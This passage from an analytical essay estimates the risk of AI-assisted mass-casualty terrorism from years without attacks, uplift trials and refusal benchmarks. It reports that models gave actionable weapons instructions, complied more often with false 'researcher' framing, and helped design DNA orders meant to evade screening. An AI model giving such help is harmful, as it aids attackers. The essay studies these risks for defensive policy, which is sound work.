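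Suppose the true rate before AI was one attack a century and AI has since multiplied it by ten. The chance of 3.4 years without an attack would fall only from 97% to 71%, so we would probably have seen no attacks even with the tenfold increase. If the old rate was at its ceiling of 0.06 attacks a year, the same increase would lower the chance from 82% to 13%, and the absence of attacks would be fairly good evidence against it. But the old rate could be anywhere below the ceiling, and the lower it was, the less we can learn about AI's effect from the recent years without an attack.

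The history also supports some optimism. Even Aum Shinrikyo killed far fewer people than it wanted to. Past attackers often failed, and AI has to help new ones overcome whatever caused those failures before the rate of mass-casualty attacks can rise much. Bombs and guns have killed more than 100 people at a time much more often, so a first AI-assisted attack on that scale is more likely to involve explosives or guns than a virus. That would fit the forecast in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, that extremists' use of AI will probably have a "cumulative rather than revolutionary" effect.

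### The Lucretius problem

Optimists often reply that the absence of attacks is some evidence that the danger is absent. They are right if a real danger would have made an attack more likely during the period. The likelihood ratio measures how strong this evidence is. It is 28 when the alternative is one attack a year, which makes the quiet years nearly decisive, but only 1.04 when the alternative is the experts' higher estimate for an epidemic, which makes them almost worthless as evidence.

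Another objection is that the past may be a poor guide to mass-casualty attacks. The Roman poet Lucretius wrote that a river seems enormous to someone who has never seen a larger one. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses "the Lucretius problem" for the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. People often use the term for the narrower mistake of treating the worst event so far as the worst that can happen.

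Carpenter and colleagues use a standard insurance model, in which the total loss is the sum of the damage from all harmful events. The model treats the number of events in a given time and the damage each one does as separate unknowns. A period without any events provides some information about how often they happen, but none about how much damage one would do.

The paper also sorts possible catastrophes into those that have been observed, those that have been imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. The rule of three requires a defined category of event to count, so it cannot help with attacks that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues want one team to write detailed scenarios and another to estimate their probability and cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate losses from a car bomb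 that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Carpenter (2026) proposes in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* that the US government run the same kind of exercise for the most severe AI risks.

Imagined disasters can mislead people too. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, argues that before 2001, stories of technological doom distracted Americans from the rising danger of jihadist attacks, and that officials are repeating the mistake with AI. This is a reasonable warning about where to direct attention. But the attacks of 11 September 2001 also illustrate the Lucretius problem, the mistake of assuming that the worst event so far is the worst possible. The hijackers used simple tools and killed nearly 3,000 people, several times as many as any earlier terrorist attack.

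Carpenter and colleagues think their method could also reduce excessive fear, because a vague catastrophe can seem likely until someone has to write down each step. That seems plausible, and the exercise can reveal assumptions and expose some bad ones. But an insurer's estimate for an event that has never happened still rests on judgement, because the exercise cannot supply the missing data.

### When survival biases the evidence

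Some philosophers also object that survivors would find in their history no attack that killed everyone, however dangerous the world was, because such an attack would have left nobody to look back. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises when only people in a certain position can observe the evidence.

The size of the selection effect depends on how many people the event would kill. Imagine two equally likely histories that begin with the same number of people, one with a catastrophe and one without. With no selection effect, half of the people alive afterwards would be in the history without a catastrophe. The table shows how this share changes with the death toll.

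| Deaths in the catastrophe | Share of survivors who see a quiet history |
|---|---|
| 100 people | 50% |
| 15% of humanity | 54% |
| 99% of humanity | 99% |
| Everyone | 100% |

Observer selection bias is far too small to matter for an attack that kills 100 people out of about eight billion. It is small even at Bostrom's threshold for devastation, where 85% of people would survive to notice. The absence of an event stops being evidence only when the event would bring humanity near extinction, and philosophers disagree about how to reason in that case. Observer selection is therefore no reason to dismiss the absence of mass-casualty attacks, though it is a reason not to treat humanity's survival so far as proof that extinction is unlikely.

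### What smaller attacks and near misses add

Large attacks are rare, so it helps to estimate their rate from smaller ones. Leaving aside any attacks by Boko Haram, the New Delhi explosion appears to be the only documented attack since July 2023 in which AI played some part and at least ten people died. One event in 3.4 years is a rate of about 0.3 a year. If attacks ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, attacks with at least 100 deaths would happen about 0.03 times a year, or once every 34 years.

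This figure is far below the ceiling of 0.9, and it uses information that the count of zero leaves out. But it is very uncertain because it rests on only one event. Even if the tenfold rule is exactly right, the true rate of attacks with 100 deaths could be anywhere from less than one in a thousand years to about one in six years. ChatGPT probably contributed little in New Delhi, and if so, the rate of attacks that AI made possible would be even lower.

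The method fails for the largest events. Extending the tenfold rule to Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths gives a rate of around two events per billion years. That number is meaningless, because no bomb or gun could kill a billion people, and a contagious virus spreads in a way that bombs don't, so data on bombings and shootings can't be used to estimate the odds of an attack with a virus. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the same difficulty in insurance. When a single loss can be far larger than all the others, selling more policies adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds money to pay for it. Similarly, a thousand small attacks may provide very little information about the risk of the largest one.

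*Open Questions On Open Weights* argues, more hopefully, that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective. At first, an anthrax campaign might kill two people instead of one. The essay predicts that governments will panic at that point and ban whatever they need to. If so, a lack of small AI-assisted attacks would be reassuring about large ones, because the small ones should come first.

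The author also gives the best objection, which is that attempts are so rare and AI improves so fast that there may be none during the interval. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each doubling takes six months and someone attempts an attack every two years on average, the chance of at least one attempt in the interval is roughly 89%. If each doubling takes two months, the chance falls to roughly 53%. The author thinks AI will also make attempts more frequent, which would raise these chances.

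Even then, a small attack works as a warning only if investigators discover AI's role and publish it. The argument also assumes that effectiveness rises smoothly. That is plausible for explosives, where a somewhat better bomb kills somewhat more people, but less so for viruses, because one that spreads poorly soon dies out, while one that spreads a little better can start an epidemic. Small failures with anthrax, which rarely passes from person to person, wouldn't show how close anyone was to making a contagious virus.

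Near misses can add more information than successful attacks because there should be more of them. If police stop nine out of ten plots that could kill 100 people, a rate of 0.1 successful attacks a year would mean one serious plot a year. The chance of seeing neither an attack nor a foiled plot in 3.4 years would then be only 3%. A complete record with no attacks or foiled plots would therefore be strong evidence against that rate, which is hard to test by counting successful attacks alone.

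Some near misses are on record. Before the New Delhi explosion, Indian police had seized almost three tonnes of suspected bomb-making material from the same network. Detonated in one crowded place, that much could have killed more than 100 people, as the Oklahoma City bomb did. We don't know whether the network planned this, or whether AI gave it any help that mattered. This uncertainty makes near misses hard to count, and police may also keep the most serious ones secret. Much of the detail about the teenager arrested in Montreal in August 2026 was still secret when ICCT described the case.

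### The Belfer Center's predictions

Researchers can also prepare for the first large attack by stating in advance what they expect it to look like. In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on 15 October 2026, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Juelich and others imagine that such an event has happened and ask what mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might have led to it. They end with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. The predictions concern the form of the attack, so a year without one doesn't refute them. The Belfer Center's *Technical AI Governance Research* says that the work draws on the last three years of criminal misuse. That record gives the work a firm basis but also exposes it to the Lucretius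 problem, the mistake of treating the worst past event as the worst possible, which the scenarios can only partly correct.

In an interview reported in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper said he thinks the likely routes to great harm are fairly easy to predict, since developers and government institutes already concentrate on biological, chemical and cyber risks. A first major attack with ordinary explosives would suggest that this focus was too narrow. He also expects a very large attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. This is a fairly safe prediction because it excludes only well-protected closed models. Knowing which of the two is more likely would be more useful, but if an attacker ran a model privately, investigators might have no way to tell which kind it was.

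The Belfer researchers count a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They chose these numbers because some laws on frontier AI use similar ones. Their threshold is easier to reach than 100 deaths. For example, the ransomware attack on Jaguar Land Rover did more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, so a politically motivated attack of the same size would qualify even if it hurt no one. Incidents that meet the lower threshold should happen more often, so a few years without one would be better evidence that the risk is low.

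### Which observations would change the estimate most

More years without a mass-casualty attack will not settle the disagreement between people who expect one every ten years and people who expect one every fifty. The table shows how much each new observation would multiply the odds of one rate against the other. The row on foiled plots assumes that police stop nine out of ten plots and make public every one they stop.

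| New observation | Change in the odds |
|---|---|
| One more year without an attack | 1.08 times in favour of the lower rate |
| Ten more years without an attack | 2.2 times in favour of the lower rate |
| One year with neither an attack nor a foiled plot | 2.2 times in favour of the lower rate |
| One confirmed attack | 5 times in favour of the higher rate |
| Two confirmed attacks | 25 times in favour of the higher rate |

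A single attack would have about as much weight as twenty quiet years. It would shift the comparison between yearly attacks and one every fifty years even more, turning the 28-to-1 advantage that the lower rate has gained since 2023 into a disadvantage of almost 2 to 1. An attack that has already happened could also count. If investigators established that AI had made a real contribution to the Mafa massacre in Nigeria, the count would change from zero to one. But researchers should count such raids separately from attacks by individuals acting alone with new weapons, which would be much better evidence for the vulnerable-world hypothesis.

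Fuller reporting of foiled plots would be one of the easiest ways to learn more. If police and AI developers regularly published what the attackers had planned, which model they used and what it added, we could learn as much from one year of such reports as from ten years of waiting. Direct tests of what novices can do with uncensored models would also help, because they can show whether the means to carry out a mass-casualty attack have spread before anyone has used them.

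Some striking findings would change the estimate much less. According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office reported on 18 November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. Chatbots would be about as likely to write such plans in a world where attacks stay rare as in one where attacks are about to become common, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. A test in which people had to carry out the difficult steps would distinguish the two worlds much better.

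## Why has there been no mass-casualty attack so far?

At least six reasons could plausibly explain why no documented AI-assisted attack has killed 100 people. Few people want to kill on that scale, and those who do mostly choose guns and bombs. AI models may have given them too little help, and materials and laboratory skill are still hard to get. Safeguards and police may have stopped some attempts, and other attackers may simply need more time. Several of these reasons could be true at once, but they won't all last. Better models remove any protection that came from earlier models giving bad advice, even though they don't change what most people want. The forecast for the next few years therefore depends on which reasons mattered most.

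### Few people want mass death

Terrorist groups usually want political change, and indiscriminate mass killing rarely helps them get it. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian point out in their CSIS brief that even Islamic State has supporters it would not want to harm. They worry more about cults like Aum Shinrikyo and about people the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society in general and have no supporters to lose.

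Some people have tried to use such weapons, but their plots have rarely caused many casualties. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the following figures from a database of plots by non-state groups, counting the injured as casualties. The zero for biological plots must leave out the 1984 salmonella attack in Oregon.

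| Weapon | Plots with apparent intent to release it | Plots in which the attackers released it | Plots with at least 100 casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 | 11 |
| Biological | 89 | 23 | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 | 0 |

Many of these plotters probably never hoped to hurt 100 people, so the table doesn't show how many wanted mass death. But with 518 plots on record, a shortage of willing people can't fully explain why there has been no mass-casualty attack, and some of those who wanted one must have failed to carry it out.

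The fact that few people want to carry out a mass-casualty attack also offers less protection if AI gives more of them the means. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, argues in a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that AI makes it easier to organise as well. In his view, a handful of committed people can now build capabilities that once required an intelligence service.

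If the main protection is that few people want to carry out mass-casualty attacks, such attacks should stay rare over the next few years. Any increase should follow the growth of nihilistic movements rather than the release of new models.

### Guns and bombs are good enough

Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to CSIS. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, CTC Sentinel, 2026) argues that these weapons are cheap and reliable, while a failed experiment with a new method wastes money and can expose a whole network to the police.

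Two lists of what makes a technology attractive to terrorists include being cheap, simple, reliable and easy to obtain. The Provisional IRA, for example, set off bombs with a Swiss timer made to remind drivers that their parking was about to run out. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, but it has never demonstrated a serious ability to use them.

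Glazzard and colleagues conclude that AI makes some terrorist work more efficient, but they see little evidence that it makes terrorists much more capable. They also warn that exaggerating the danger does harm. Fear that terrorists would get weapons of mass destruction helped justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Politicians later warned of devastating cyber attacks by terrorists, but nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyber attack to a terrorist organisation.

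Hadley agrees with nearly all of this reasoning but argues that, judged by the same lists, an uncensored model on private hardware is close to an ideal terrorist technology. Such a model is cheap, simple, easy to adapt and hard to detect.

He makes a good case for the model as a tool, but an attacker also has to choose a weapon. A rifle meets the criteria with or without AI, while a virus is hard to make, unpredictable and dangerous to handle. Terrorists who prefer simple methods would therefore use an uncensored model mainly to plan ordinary attacks, much as former Boko Haram members say their group used AI.

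This preference could weaken if AI made a difficult weapon simple. We can't rule that out from the lists, because they describe what terrorists have chosen from the options they had, and Glazzard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has properly tested them. Unless AI does make such a weapon simple, we should expect somewhat more competent shootings and bombings and very few attacks with new kinds of weapons.

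### Models have not helped enough

Uplift trials measure how much AI helps, usually by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Gupta and colleagues summarise the early ones. In a RAND study published in 2024, 15 teams planned biological attacks, and access to a language model from 2023 did not significantly change how viable their plans were. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students that year and found at most a mild improvement, which could have been chance.

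These studies tested planning on paper. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on a set of biology tasks for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They could all use the internet, and 77 of them could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The only teaching they received was safety training and a short course on using AI.

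Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group made more partial progress, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

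The trial is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

A later analysis also suggests that the result is already out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The participants in 2025 were therefore held back by bad advice as well as by a lack of hands-on skill, and newer models can fix the bad advice.

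Novices gained far more from AI when they worked entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did even better alone, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

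The models clearly have the written knowledge. METR (2026) reports that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Open-weight models have since reached a similar level. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI gave 13 open-weight models a test on laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. They scored between 48% and 61%, compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts.

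AI gave a fourfold gain on a computer but only a small, uncertain one in the laboratory, which suggests that turning good advice into physical work is still hard. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) draws a similar conclusion and adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. If so, trials with novices miss some of the people who matter most. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the effect of AI, but they could check this on only one task, and all their participants were close to beginners.

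### Can AI improve a whole attack plan?

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked for Amazon, ran a much larger planning trial with 527 non-experts and an unreleased model. Participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used AI. By the researchers' definition, the model gave material uplift only for radiological attacks, and biology was the least worrying of the four fields. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

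Experts gave AI-assisted radiological plans an average 21% chance of achieving their goal of at least 100 casualties. None of the 42 real radiological plots in the database caused that many casualties. AI may have made these plans better than the real ones, but the experts may also have overrated plans that nobody had to carry out.

Reflection AI ran a smaller trial comparing its open-weight model Beam with Kimi K3. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, using only the model they were given. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi group's combined score.

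Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help with biological weapons. The trial can't support such a broad conclusion, because it had only 20 participants and no comparison group without AI. The median score of zero is also weak reassurance, because a single successful user could be enough to cause a catastrophe. One participant scored 56, which might be due to chance or might show that a minority of novices can get much more out of these models than the rest.

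If there have been no mass-casualty attacks mainly because models are too weak, that protection should disappear within a few years. We would expect novices using AI to start doing clearly better in laboratory trials, and more serious plots to follow. Open-weight models would reach the same level some months after closed ones.

### What the Tech Against Terrorism benchmark measures

Models can also refuse to help an attacker. Hadley reports the first results of a Tech Against Terrorism benchmark that measures how often models agree to help terrorists. Graders assessed almost 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. About a third gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return.

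The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about subjects such as avoiding detection. They also complied far more often when the user claimed to be a researcher (42%) than when the user stated a harmful purpose for the same request (17%).

Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about explosives or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond what searches of public sources turned up. Nine of them gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. But each model gave about 90 responses on average, so one such answer is weak evidence of how reliable a model would be as an assistant.

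Each test in the benchmark was a single written question, with no follow-ups or attempts to get around a refusal, and the questions covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on Tech Against Terrorism's list. Hadley therefore calls every figure a lower bound. That is reasonable for the models' willingness to help, since a persistent user would probably get more out of them. But the figures don't set a lower bound on danger, because the benchmark didn't test whether anyone could use the answers to carry out an attack. The averages also combine large and small models, so they are a poor guide to the strongest ones.

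The results make it hard to credit refusals with preventing attacks. If about a third of such requests get useful answers, either few dangerous people are asking or the answers aren't enough to carry out an attack.

### Materials, skill and DNA orders

Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and 94% still didn't complete the core tasks. An attacker would also have to get the equipment and materials without attracting attention, then turn the result into a weapon, neither of which the trial tested.

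Practical skill is also easy to lose. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* describes how Islamic State's vehicle bombs declined in quality towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers had been killed. The group had built such bombs for years, but it evidently found the engineers' experience hard to replace.

Some biologists think this barrier is overrated. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological harm requires only basic laboratory skills. The laboratory trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without AI succeeded at one task that the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But very few completed the whole sequence, as an attacker would have to.

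Another barrier is that many companies that make DNA screen orders to avoid supplying the genetic material of a dangerous virus. Reflection AI tested whether open-weight models could design orders that would get past such checks. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, at 46%, while Beam scored 28%. The test covered only ten sequences, AI models did the grading and nobody placed a real order, so the scores don't show that a supplier would have sent the DNA. They do suggest that suppliers will need to keep improving their checks as models get better.

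Governments could require stricter checks on DNA purchases. The physician Céline Gounder, in *Anthropic report* (2026), sees gaps in DNA screening and in US federal rules on risky research. Stricter checks would protect against misuse of both open-weight and closed models, because every DNA buyer would face the same check.

Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as limited partly because of "real-world barriers to misuse that lie outside the model". That rating is fair while those barriers hold, but Reflection doesn't control them and can't withdraw Beam if they weaken.

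If these barriers are the main protection, biological attacks should stay rare as long as governments and suppliers maintain them. Automated laboratories could change this faster than better chatbots could, because a customer could order an experiment without the skill to do it. Access to those laboratories may then become as important as access to DNA.

### Safeguards and police

Police have prevented some violence. The arrest of the teenager in Montreal and the seizure of suspected bomb-making material before the New Delhi explosion both relied on traditional police powers. AI may strengthen these powers. Byman and Subrahmanian expect it to help agencies notice suspicious purchases and connect scattered records, though it will also lead agencies to suspect innocent people.

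There is much less evidence that safeguards on closed models stopped anyone who would have killed 100 people. The biology cases Anthropic published involved working scientists with no known intent to harm. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Some would-be attackers may have given up after a refusal or never tried for fear of being reported, but such cases would leave hardly any trace.

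Open-weight models have weaker safeguards even before anyone tries to remove them. Reflection AI gave the same 13 models, with their safeguards intact, 398 high-risk biology requests that they should have refused. Beam refused 65% and two other American models refused 61% and 77%, but none of the remaining ten refused more than 36%. Two uncensored models in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

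Open-weight models weaken police work less than they weaken monitoring by AI developers. An attacker who runs a model privately still has to buy materials, may need accomplices and may reveal the plan to someone. But police would lose any warning from the model's developer, which could matter most when attackers act alone and tell nobody.

Hosting companies could fill part of this gap for the largest models. Hadley wants them to check customers who run uncensored models at scale, but he warns that someone could offer an uncensored frontier model as an online service from a country with lax rules.

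If closed-model safeguards have held back many attackers, attempts should rise as open-weight models become good enough to replace closed ones. If police have prevented most attacks, foiled plots should keep appearing, but fewer of them should be discovered through AI companies' records.

### Too little time

Terrorists often need years to learn how to use a new technology. Broekaert and Clarke describe four phases. Early users experiment and often fail, then improve their methods as commercial products improve. After a breakthrough, effective use rises sharply. Finally, governments respond, and the two sides adapt to each other.

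Islamic State's official guidance suggests that the group was still at an early stage with AI in 2025. In June, its branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan published advice on AI in its English-language magazine. The magazine called using AI a personal religious duty, then retracted the claim. A second article suggested asking a chatbot for business ideas, such as a modest fashion company. Broekaert and Clarke found little understanding of the technology in either article.

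However, a group's public guidance may lag well behind what its specialists can do, as Boko Haram's AI units show. Hadley also points out that court cases concern events from months or years earlier, so they are a slow way to learn what attackers are doing.

Lack of time could explain any number of years without an attack, so the explanation is useful only with a deadline and some expected signs of progress before it. If terrorists are following the four phases, the next few years should bring more failed but increasingly competent attempts, and then some successes. If there is still no sign of this by about 2030, despite several more generations of open-weight models, lack of time will be a poor explanation for the absence of conventional attacks. Biological weapons can take longer to prepare, so the same deadline would be too early for them.

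### Why the same quiet years support opposite forecasts

The rarity of motives, attackers' preference for simple weapons, controls on materials and police work can all keep protecting people through the next few generations of open-weight models. Models' bad advice and the safeguards on closed models protect people less as open-weight models improve, and attackers will eventually have had the time they need. The need for hands-on skill falls between these two groups, because a good tutor or an automated laboratory could reduce it.

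People who think lasting protections have prevented attacks will find the years since 2023 reassuring, while those who credit temporary protections will expect the risk to rise soon. The next table shows how both views could fit the same record by comparing two imaginary worlds with the same low rate of mass-casualty attacks. In both worlds, better models then make each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, up to a maximum of 100%.

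| | Few attempts, good odds | Many attempts, poor odds |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.1 | 10 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 50% | 0.5% |
| Attacks per year | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance of no attack in 3.4 years | 84% | 84% |
| Chance of success with better models | 100% | 5% |
| Attacks per year with better models | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Years without a mass-casualty attack are equally likely in both worlds, so they aren't evidence for either one. But better models double the rate of attacks in the first world, to one every ten years, and raise it to one every two years in the second.

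The real situation probably differs by weapon. Guns and bombs already work, so the number of people who want to kill 100 others may matter more than how well AI can advise them. Chemical and biological plots look more like the world of many attempts and poor odds, since hundreds of plotters have tried and very few have caused mass casualties. Better models could therefore change the risk from biology more than the risk from bombs, although biology starts from a much lower rate. Many past plotters had modest aims, so the number of serious attempts is probably far below the ten a year in the table.

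Repeating the laboratory trial with newer models would help show which protections are lasting and which are temporary. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues said that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, they would consider a human-caused outbreak only twice as likely. This suggests that they expect other barriers to hold even if novices become much more skilled, although their outbreak forecasts also include laboratory accidents. Reflection AI has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. If novices using those models still fail, that will be much stronger evidence for lasting barriers than another year without an attack.
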